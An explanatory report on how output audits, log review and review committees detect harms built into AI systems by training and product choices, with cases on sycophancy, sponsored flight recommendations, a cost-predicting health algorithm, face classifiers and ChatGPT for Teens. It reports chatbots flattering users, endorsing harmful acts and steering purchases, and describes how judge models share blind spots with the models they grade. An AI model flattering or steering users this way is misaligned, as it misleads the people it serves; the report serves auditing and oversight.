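# How well audits and review committees detect harmful AI behaviour caused by early design choices

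## How early design choices set an AI system's default behaviour

An AI system's default behaviour is what it does when nobody has told it to do otherwise. A chatbot, for example, answers in a certain tone, contradicts its users more or less readily, refuses some requests and favours some products over others. Much of this comes from decisions people made while building the system, such as what to train it on, what to reward, which rules to write down and which features to switch on. An *upstream default* is an early decision of this kind that determines what the system does unless someone changes it. Some upstream defaults cause harm, which recurs from user to user because the system is working as its makers set it up. *Default-set harm* is this recurring harm, as distinct from harm from occasional errors.

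Most of these systems are products that companies build around a large language model, a program that generates text after training on very large collections of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates such a model. OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from general text and fine-tunes it on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, each answer is scored, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Someone then puts the model into a product with further instructions and features. Marsh, in *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, describes a longer chain, from the decision about what a tool is for to the business model that funds it.

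### Where the defaults come from

The earliest decision is what the system has to predict or maximise. Researchers at the developer usually make it, often by following the rest of their field. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then tune it to do well on tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both stages reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. The choice shows up in the outputs as confident falsehoods where a careful person would admit to being unsure.

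The developer's data teams then choose the training data and the people who will write or rate answers. These choices affect what the model knows and which kinds of answer it favours. Wu observed developers at a Swiss-Maltese foundation in late 2023 for *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024), and argues that developers' values influence every step, including the assembly of datasets, and that most ethics audits happen too late to detect this.

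One early design choice is how to collect human preference data, which developers gather by showing people alternative answers and asking which is better. Critics have long suspected that training on this data teaches *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) scored the answers in three such datasets by how far they validated the user. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries, the two figures were nearly equal. The datasets differed most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims. On these claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the more validating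 answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less validating one. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, so the study is weak evidence that people simply prefer flattery. It is better evidence that the choice of raters and the question they are asked affect how strongly a dataset rewards agreement.

A *reward signal* is a score that training uses to make some responses more likely and others less. The developer's training team picks the signals and their weights. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a reward model learns from raters' choices to score any answer to a prompt. Training then adjusts the language model to raise that score, while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point. Any quirk in the scoring can therefore spread to answers that no rater saw.

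*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) reports that the same base model behaved markedly differently when trained against each of three popular reward models, although all three were meant to capture general quality in dialogue. Only one of the three versions learned to validate users' feelings. The weighting of reward signals also matters. OpenAI found that a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped to make GPT-4o more sycophantic after its April 2025 update.

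Some developers use another model to score answers during training, and the wording of its marking scheme also shapes the trained model's default behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against schemes that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than the same model trained against schemes that played those values down. They had picked these values because they were likely to produce this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

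Developers also write down how a model should behave in a *behaviour specification*, a document used in training and evaluation. Anthropic's specification, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), states that its content directly shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that dozens of employees have contributed text to the company's specification and that staff from many departments approve the final version. OpenAI's specification separates hard rules, which no user can lift, from defaults, which users and the businesses building on the model can override. The term "upstream default" is broader and includes choices such as the reward signal, which nobody can override by asking. Following the specification gives the model's outputs consistent habits. For instance, a model asked for a business plan for a tobacco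 company should supply it, and would breach the specification by first demanding an ethical justification.

The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the developer or deployer places before the user's messages. The deployer is the company that offers the product, and it may rent the model from someone else. A few words in the system prompt can change the model's behaviour in every conversation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats an experiment in which the system prompt hinted at sponsorship. In the original, most of the leading models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price. In the repeat, ten open-source models made the sponsored recommendation 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The sponsored recommendation was therefore a default that users could easily override if they knew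 to ask for a table.

The last choices are product settings, such as memory, age limits and content filters, which product managers usually decide. OpenAI notes that its specification describes the model, not the whole product, and that features such as memory also matter. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, the largest effect they measured in deployment. Safeguards for users under 18 help only the teenagers the product identifies as under 18.

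Settings also interact. *Caught in the Cascade*, by Neumann and Singh, describes a hypothetical mental health chatbot whose user writes that they feel overwhelmed. The memory feature retrieves earlier messages about deadlines, the therapeutic guidelines switch to a workplace protocol, and the safety filter escalates the case as potential burnout. Each layer works as its owner intended, but together they turn a passing remark into a high-priority case.

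### An occasional error and a default-set harm

A hypothetical shopping assistant tells a customer that a vacuum cleaner costs £129 when the price is £149. The customer notices the error at the checkout, the shop apologises, and the next customer gets the right price. A second hypothetical assistant quotes every price correctly but always recommends the more expensive of two suitable machines, because its developer used revenue as the reward in training and answers that sold the more expensive machine scored higher. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the next customer will get the same advice. The motive is ordinary, since, as *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out, shopping sites that charge sellers a share of the price earn more when people buy more expensive versions of a product.

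A reviewer would struggle to object to any of the second assistant's answers, because the more expensive machine does have a stronger motor and a longer guarantee, and plenty of honest shop assistants would have suggested it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a subtler version in a synthetic test. The platform only chooses which question to ask the customer, and it asks about a feature on which the favoured product excels. The customer answers truthfully and the recommender follows the answer, but the customer can still end up with a product that meets their needs less well. The test involved no real shoppers, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how common it is.

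Monitoring the assistant over time would not help much either, because many monitoring tools detect change, and this week's recommendations match last week's. The reviewer needs an *external baseline*, a standard of comparison from outside the system, such as human answers, another model or a measured outcome. Other models can serve as baselines because their defaults differ. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with nearly identical reasoning scores reacted in opposite ways to a user's false premise, and treats the difference as a design choice. Such differences in output show that the behaviour was avoidable, but they cannot by themselves establish that anyone chose it deliberately.

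An assistant may cause harm while complying fully with its written rules. A rule against false claims, for example, does not cover harmful behaviour that involves no false claims. Rules can also permit harm. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots allowed romantic talk with children. Even when a rule addresses the cause of the harm, it may be impossible to check compliance from the assistant's answers. OpenAI commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, and it describes commitments of this type as going beyond directly measurable behaviour. Verifying such a commitment requires examining how the assistant was trained.

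A harm caused by a default should be easier to find than an occasional error, because it happens all the time. If the first assistant misquotes a price once in ten thousand conversations, a reviewer who reads a hundred of them has about a 1% chance of seeing the mistake. The second assistant's habit appears in every conversation where two suitable machines were on offer, but the reviewer has no reason to compare prices across conversations. Some defaults only change how often a behaviour occurs, as the user profiles did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test. Reviewers can detect that pattern only by comparing many answers with the setting on and off.

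### The checks and what reviewers may see

Companies, researchers and regulators use several checks that might catch such a pattern:

- An *output-level audit* judges a system by its responses, without examining how anyone built it.
- *Log review* is the examination of stored conversations or actions from real use, by people or by software.
- *Release review* means the tests and approvals that a model or product must pass before users receive it. OpenAI listed its own in 2025 as standard test sets, hands-on trials by staff, safety tests and small experiments with live users.
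- A *review committee* is a group, inside or outside a company, that advises on or approves products, rules or risks.

A reviewer's verdict depends on their *review criterion*, the written or unwritten standard for deciding whether an output is acceptable. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) makes this explicit for robustness audits, in which the auditor weighs evidence against a stated claim, within a stated scope, by stated criteria. An auditor who checks only factual accuracy will pass the second shopping assistant, no matter how many answers they read.

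Reviewers also differ in what they may look at. *Black-box access* lets them send inputs and see outputs only. *White-box access* also lets them examine and modify the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). *Outside-the-box access* lets them see how people built and deployed the system, through data, code, documents and internal test results. The term "outside-the-box access" comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which argues that this access lets auditors trace a problem to the developer's data and methods.

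Definitions of white-box access vary. The glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes training data. A narrower definition, covering only the model's internals, is more useful for examining harm caused by early design choices, since a model's weights don't record why somebody chose revenue as the reward. An approval email might record the reason, and Brundage and colleagues include such emails, along with system prompts and board minutes, among the things a company can show an auditor.

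Few reviewers have full access to an AI system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that outside researchers often have black-box access, while internal teams may see everything technical. It adds that no single party has a complete view, because users meet behaviour that controlled tests never produce. A company that rents its model has an intermediate level of access. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it typically has the logs and the system prompts in force but not the weights or training data. A shop that rents its model could therefore read every recommendation its assistant made without learning what the developer had rewarded during training.

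For a check to end a harm caused by a default, the people running it must see the behaviour, recognise it as harmful, and reach someone who can change the cause. To see it, they need access to the right conversations, with the relevant settings switched on, and they need enough of them if the default only makes the behaviour more or less frequent. To recognise it as harmful, they need a criterion that covers the harm and, usually, an external baseline, because the system's own record will look normal. Who can change the cause depends on where the default was set. The shop can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, but if the preference for more expensive machines comes from the reward, the developer has to retrain the model, and the shop's reviewers need a way to make the developer do it. *Change control*, a rule that nobody may alter a setting or document without a recorded reason, an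 owner and an approval, shortens the search because a reviewer who finds the setting can see who is responsible for it.

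## What a sample of outputs can reveal

The simplest way to audit a system's outputs is to read a sample of them. Whether this finds a harm depends on how common the harm is, how many outputs the reviewer reads, how easily they recognise the harm, and whether the criterion they apply covers it. For harm caused by early design choices, the criterion usually matters most, and a short calculation shows why.

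### The chance of finding a harm

Suppose a harm appears in a share *r* of a system's outputs, and a reviewer whose criterion covers this kind of harm recognises it with probability *d* when they see it. One output picked at random then leads to a finding with probability *r·d*. Over *n* such outputs, the chance of no finding is (1 − *r·d*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *r·d*)^*n*.

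If the criterion does not cover the harm, the reviewer passes every affected output, however many they read. With *q* as the chance that the criterion covers the harm, the overall chance of detection is:

P = q × [1 − (1 − r·d)^n]

This assumes that the outputs are independent random draws from real use, and that the reviewer is equally likely to recognise each affected output, regardless of whether they recognised the others. It also applies *q* once to the whole review, because the reviewer uses the same criterion for every output. A single recognised output counts as a finding, although in practice a reviewer might dismiss it as a fluke.

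Real audits often break the first assumption. If a harm affects 1% of conversations and every answer within them, a reviewer who reads 1,000 answers from 1,000 separate conversations will almost certainly find it, but one who reads 1,000 answers from ten long conversations has about a 10% chance, because they have made only ten draws.

Suppose an occasional error appears in 1 of every 10,000 outputs, the criterion covers it, and the reviewer always recognises it. The chance of finding no errors in *n* outputs is (1 − *r*)^*n*, where *r* is the error rate. When *r* is small, this is close to e^(−*rn*), which falls to about 5% when *rn* is 3. The reviewer therefore needs to read about 3/*r* outputs, or 30,000, for a 95% chance of detection. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that a reviewer who reads *n* outputs and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error affects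 fewer than 3/*n* of all outputs. A reviewer who recognises only half of the affected outputs needs to read 60,000 for the same chance of detection.

A default that affects 30% of outputs is far easier to find. If the reviewer always recognises it, reading nine outputs gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one affected output, since 0.7^9 is about 0.04. A reviewer who recognises only one affected output in ten needs 99 outputs for about a 95% chance, which is perhaps a day's reading.

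If *q* is 0.4, the criterion has a 40% chance of covering the harm. Nine outputs then give a 38% chance of detection and 30,000 give 40%, which is the maximum for any sample size. Adding a second reviewer with the same criterion doesn't help, but adding one whose criterion has an independent 40% chance of covering the harm raises the maximum to 64%.

The value of 0.4 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure *q* directly, because that would require a complete list of the harms a system might cause. But the calculation does show that auditors should focus on the criterion reviewers use to identify harm. Harms set by defaults tend to be frequent, so a modest sample will usually contain plenty of examples, and whether reviewers find them depends mainly on whether their criterion counts them as harms.

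### Comparing a system with its own past

Comparing one month's outputs with the previous month's misses a default that has been there since launch. If an assistant has always flattered its users in 30% of its answers, a reviewer comparing May with June will find no difference, just as they would for an assistant that never flattered anyone.

Comparing the assistant's answers with an external baseline would reveal its habit of flattery. If the assistant flatters in 30% of its answers and human advisers flatter in 10% of theirs to the same questions, about 60 answers from each source would usually be enough to detect the difference. But the baseline has to be free of the problem being measured. Another company's model may have learned the same habit from similar data, and human answers contain human prejudices.

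Comparison with the past is still useful when an update changes a default, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. Small changes are expensive to detect, however. Suppose a harmful behaviour rises from 10% of outputs to 12%. The reviewer will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the real change. The standard formula for the number of outputs needed from each version is:

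n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% chance of success. The answer is about 3,800 outputs per version, or more than 7,600 in all. At five minutes each, that is over 600 hours of reading. Because the difference is squared, a shift of one point instead of two needs nearly four times as many. (This is an ordinary hypothesis test, the form in which Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, propose to cast AI audits in general.)

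Imperfect grading increases the required sample size further. If the reviewer catches 80% of the affected outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the measured rates become 12.5% and 14%. The measured difference shrinks to 1.5 points, and the required sample grows to about 8,000 outputs per version. A team that reads a few hundred outputs before and after each update can detect a large jump, but it will miss most changes of this size, and several small changes in a row can add up to a large one.

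### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing accurately

The best-documented case of a default that passed its checks comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

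The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the cost of the patient's care in the coming year. It does not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

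The early design choice was to predict cost as a stand-in for medical need. This was reasonable, since sicker people generally cost more, insurers already hold the data, and the programme exists partly to save money.

The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. They used insurance claims and health records to link each score to what happened to the patient afterwards.

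They first compared the scores with costs and found that the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor would have passed the algorithm if they had checked only whether it predicted cost equally well for both groups, or only whether it ignored race. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, and measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. For this harm, that evaluation had a *q* of zero in the detection formula, so a larger sample of patients would not have made detection more likely.

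A racial disparity appeared when the researchers compared the same scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The gap between cost and need explains the result. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated about $1,801 less in medical costs per year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several likely reasons, including difficulty reaching care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. An algorithm that predicted cost correctly would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

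To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors who looked at individual cases corrected very little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. A simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores gave 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors had useful information about each patient, but the algorithm's scores had already determined which patients they would consider and in what order.

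The researchers then tested the cause directly by training three new algorithms in the same way and changing only the target. They looked at the patients whom each algorithm placed in the top 3%:

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs these patients accounted for | Share of these patients who were Black |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
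| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

The usual accuracy check, which measures how well each version predicts cost, would have ranked the health-based version last and steered a developer away from it, even though it best served the programme's purpose.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. An experimental version that predicted a combination of health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

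The detailed evidence comes from one hospital, and a count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure of health because patients who rarely see a doctor receive fewer of them. This flaw would probably make the disparity look smaller than it is. The researchers found the disparity by comparing the algorithm's outputs with health records, and they could explain it because they knew what the algorithm was designed to predict. Outside researchers usually have neither the records nor that knowledge.

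Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, use this case to argue that an audit can certify the wrong target if it starts after an institution has chosen its objective. They suggest requiring auditors to name and justify any proxy, which they believe would have stopped anyone from treating cost as a minor technical choice. That may be optimistic, since the Society of Actuaries openly used cost as its measure of accuracy, and naming a proxy doesn't guarantee that anyone will question it.

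### Human answers as a baseline for sycophancy

There is no direct test for flattery, so researchers who study sycophancy have compared models' answers with people's answers to the same questions.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, sent 11,587 prompts to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Among answers that took a clear position, they measured the share in which each model explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades against those of human raters.

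The first of the three sources of prompts was a set of 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, on which human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' reported rate was 48% higher, which would mean about 58% if the increase is relative, or about 87% if it is in percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human baseline, which favours the higher figure. Under either interpretation, the models endorsed users' actions far more often than people did.

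The second source was a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues selected 2,000 posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models still endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. The human endorsement rate is zero only because the researchers chose the posts that way, so the 51% measures how often models contradict the community's verdict, not the gap between a model and a typical commenter.

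The remaining 6,560 prompts described potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the acts in 47% of them. This set had no human answers for comparison, although most people would object to forgery.

The Reddit voters are a particular group with their own norms, but the researchers report that the result held when they used other baselines, such as the judgements of paid online workers. The prompts were all in English. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, which newer models have replaced, so the exact rates may not apply to current products.

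Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test whether a higher rate of agreement does harm. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the other group and were about 10% less willing to make amends. There was no neutral version, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of endorsement from that of disapproval.

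The participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Reviewers who rely on user satisfaction would therefore see the damaging behaviour in a large share of outputs and count it as a strength.

Cheng and colleagues also developed a broader test in *ELEPHANT* (2025). It checks whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids being direct or accepts the user's framing of the problem. Across 11 models, replies protected the user's self-image in these ways 45 percentage points more often than human replies did.

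Human rates vary widely between behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applied the same scoring to human answers to the benchmark's advice questions. People validated the user's feelings in 19.3% of answers but accepted the user's framing in 63.3%. A reviewer without this baseline might be alarmed by a model that accepted the framing 65% of the time, although that is close to the human rate. For validating feelings, 65% would be more than three times the human rate.

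A baseline cannot settle what should count as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth as sycophancy. *FIGS* tested deliberately cold replies, written to minimise all three ELEPHANT scores. The replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed the part of the FIGS test that measures whether a reply gives an appropriate amount of validation. A developer who optimised for low ELEPHANT scores could therefore produce an assistant that is just unkind.

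Cheng and colleagues' own experiments give this objection some support. One experiment varied the tone of replies separately from their content. A warm tone had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, but endorsing the user's behaviour did. A criterion that penalises only endorsement is therefore closer to the demonstrated harm than one that also penalises warmth.

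ELEPHANT includes another test that needs no human answers. The researchers gave each model the same moral conflict twice, once from each person's point of view. In 48% of cases, the model told both people that they were not in the wrong. A reviewer who read only one reply might find it sensible, because the problem appears only when the two are compared. Random sampling would almost never produce such a pair, so an auditor has to construct it.

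### Automated graders with the same blind spot

Hardly anyone can afford to have people read thousands of outputs after every update, so developers and researchers often use a language model as a judge. This makes a large *n* practical but improves *q* much less, because the judge may have learned the same habits as the model it grades.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. With three wrong options, unrelated models would do so a third of the time. In a second dataset of 349 models, the average was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models,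 even when they came from different companies.

A judge model without an answer key compares each answer with the one it would give, so when it and the model being graded make the same mistake, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with nine judges and 39 models. They measured the similarity of each pair by how often the two models' answers agreed, corrected for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a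 larger Llama model 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Choosing a judge from a different company therefore only partly helps. It may help less over time, because Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

Both studies used exam questions with known answers, whereas deciding whether a reply is too flattering takes judgement. The evidence on flattery is thinner but points in the same direction. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared language-model judges with human raters on the same samples of behaviour. The judges' ratings tended to match what each model had reported about itself, while the human ratings did not. An auditor who relied on the judges would have concluded that the models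 described themselves accurately. The usual precautions, such as using several judges and reporting their agreement, do not remove a bias that all the judges share.

Using a different kind of grader does not necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with "decision models", a cheaper and faster alternative, on grading against written marking schemes. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and the automated graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The study could not identify the cause. The labels may be partly at fault, since the human raters sometimes disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

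Agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that an output is acceptable. As *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out, two models may agree because each reached the right answer independently or because similar training gave them the same tendency, and the agreement looks the same in both cases. Under the detection formula, if three graders' criteria each have an independent 40% chance of covering a harm, the chance that at least one covers it is 78%. If all three have the same gaps, the chance stays at 40%, and their unanimous verdict makes the audit look more reliable than it is.

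Human-baseline studies can have this problem too, because they often use a language model to score answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used GPT-4o, which has a record of sycophancy itself. Using the same judge for human and model answers cancels out any error that affects both equally, but it would not correct for a judge that misses flattery only when it is written in the style of a language model.

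Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against known correct answers, separately for every model it grades. For behaviour such as flattery, this means asking people to grade a subset of the outputs, which can be fairly small. If people read 300 randomly chosen outputs that the judge has passed and find nothing wrong, the rule of three implies that the judge misses harm in fewer than 1% of the outputs it passes.

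That guarantee covers only the harms that the human graders would recognise, and what they recognise depends on what the auditor asks them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated replies higher when those replies made them less willing to apologise. The Reddit voters answered a different question, whether the person had behaved badly, and the models contradicted their verdicts half the time.

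## What outside testers find by querying deployed systems

People outside a company rarely know what it rewarded in training, but anyone who can use its product can decide which inputs to send, what counts as a bad answer and whether to publish the results. In the detection formula, outsiders mainly raise *q*, the chance that the criterion covers the harm.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because a system's answers are direct evidence of what it does, unlike documents about its training. Testers can also run the same test on rival products, however they were built, and repeat it after an update. Such tests cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and auditors and companies disagree about how much more access auditors should get. But outsiders with only a customer's access have found harms that companies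 had missed or tolerated.

### Error rates by skin type and sex

The best-known example is a test of software that classifies people in photographs as men or women. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the versions that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (as Face++) were selling in 2017. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, so that the set would include many women and men with darker skin and many with lighter skin. They graded each person's skin on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and sent every photograph to all three products.

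Overall, the products classified between 88% and 94% of the faces correctly, so a customer who saw only that figure would have had little reason to worry. When the researchers split the results by skin type and sex, all three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Two of the products misclassified about a third of these women, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%.

Buolamwini and Gebru also examined two collections of faces that researchers commonly used to measure progress. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. If a developer relied on such a collection, a system could fail badly on darker-skinned women with little effect on its score. This plausibly explains how the default arose, but the researchers could not confirm it because they had no access to the companies' training data or internal tests.

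Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*. By then all three companies had seen the first results and released new versions. The researchers also added Amazon and Kairos to the test. The table gives the error rates.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
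| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% |

Microsoft's improvement shows that its earlier error rate was not a technical limit. IBM halved its rate but still misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in six. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos were selling software that misclassified these women about as often as the other companies' products had a year earlier.

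The audit is the most likely explanation for the difference, because the largest gains came within months and in the group that the first study had singled out. But it may not account for the whole difference. The researchers measured Amazon and Kairos only once, so nobody can tell from this study whether those products were improving too, and five companies is a small sample. The retest also used the same photographs, so it shows better performance on official portraits of politicians but not necessarily on other pictures.

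### Simulated teenagers and ChatGPT

A more recent test examined ChatGPT for Teens, a product that consists almost entirely of upstream defaults. OpenAI announced it on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the product as settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, ran the test and published it in October.

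The institute had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it sent the same prompts again from the same kinds of account, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. For the mental health tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists read 390 prompts in advance and decided that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number or a referral to a doctor. Testers then recorded what ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts contained.

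| What the answer contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any resource (a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource) | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

A team that compared the new mode only with the old one would have seen the share of answers with any resource fall by three points, which could easily be chance on 201 prompts, though the ten-point fall in hotline numbers is larger than chance would usually produce. The psychiatrists' list gave the institute an external baseline. By that measure, both versions offered no resource about a quarter of the time, while the institute required 95% for a pass.

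The changes were much larger within some topics. On prompts about depression, 63% of answers named a hotline before the launch and 3% afterwards. On substance use, the share rose from 4% to 58%. Before the launch, nearly every answer to the 201 prompts contained a question, usually a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% of answers contained one. Shifts this large look like the effect of a changed setting or a new model rather than a run of errors. The institute could not tell which, because any change to the underlying model between July and September would also have affected the results.

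Other behaviour hardly changed. Under OpenAI's behaviour specification for users under 18, the model should take care not to present itself as a friend or suggest that it has feelings for the user. The institute ran 168 prompts on these and related themes from two accounts, before and after the launch, and most of the answers were the same in substance. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me" in both periods. OpenAI had updated this part of the specification for the launch, but the update apparently had little effect on how the model talked.

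ChatGPT did better elsewhere. It refused explicit sexual role-play, and the clinical reviewers judged much of its advice in crisis conversations to be sound. For example, it would not give a minimum calorie target to a 13-year-old with signs of an eating disorder, and told her to see a paediatrician.

OpenAI objected most strongly to the results on parental alerts. A parent who links an account to their child's can receive a warning when OpenAI detects a high-risk conversation. The testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and held conversations of up to an hour that included explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. None of these conversations triggered an alert, but two accounts that testers had used for weeks triggered two alerts each. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of any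 one conversation.

OpenAI told Marketplace that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). The company had told the institute that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It also suggested that a technical fault may have delayed some messages, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that the institute had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched, but a launched feature can still take three hours to start on a new account.

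The objection has some merit, because the accounts that received alerts had a longer history of crisis conversations than the new accounts and had probably been linked for longer too. Either difference could explain the alerts. The informative cases are the new accounts that had been linked for more than three hours. The institute says there were some and stands by its interpretation, but in its note on the point it does not report how many there were or whether the three hours had passed before the conversations began.

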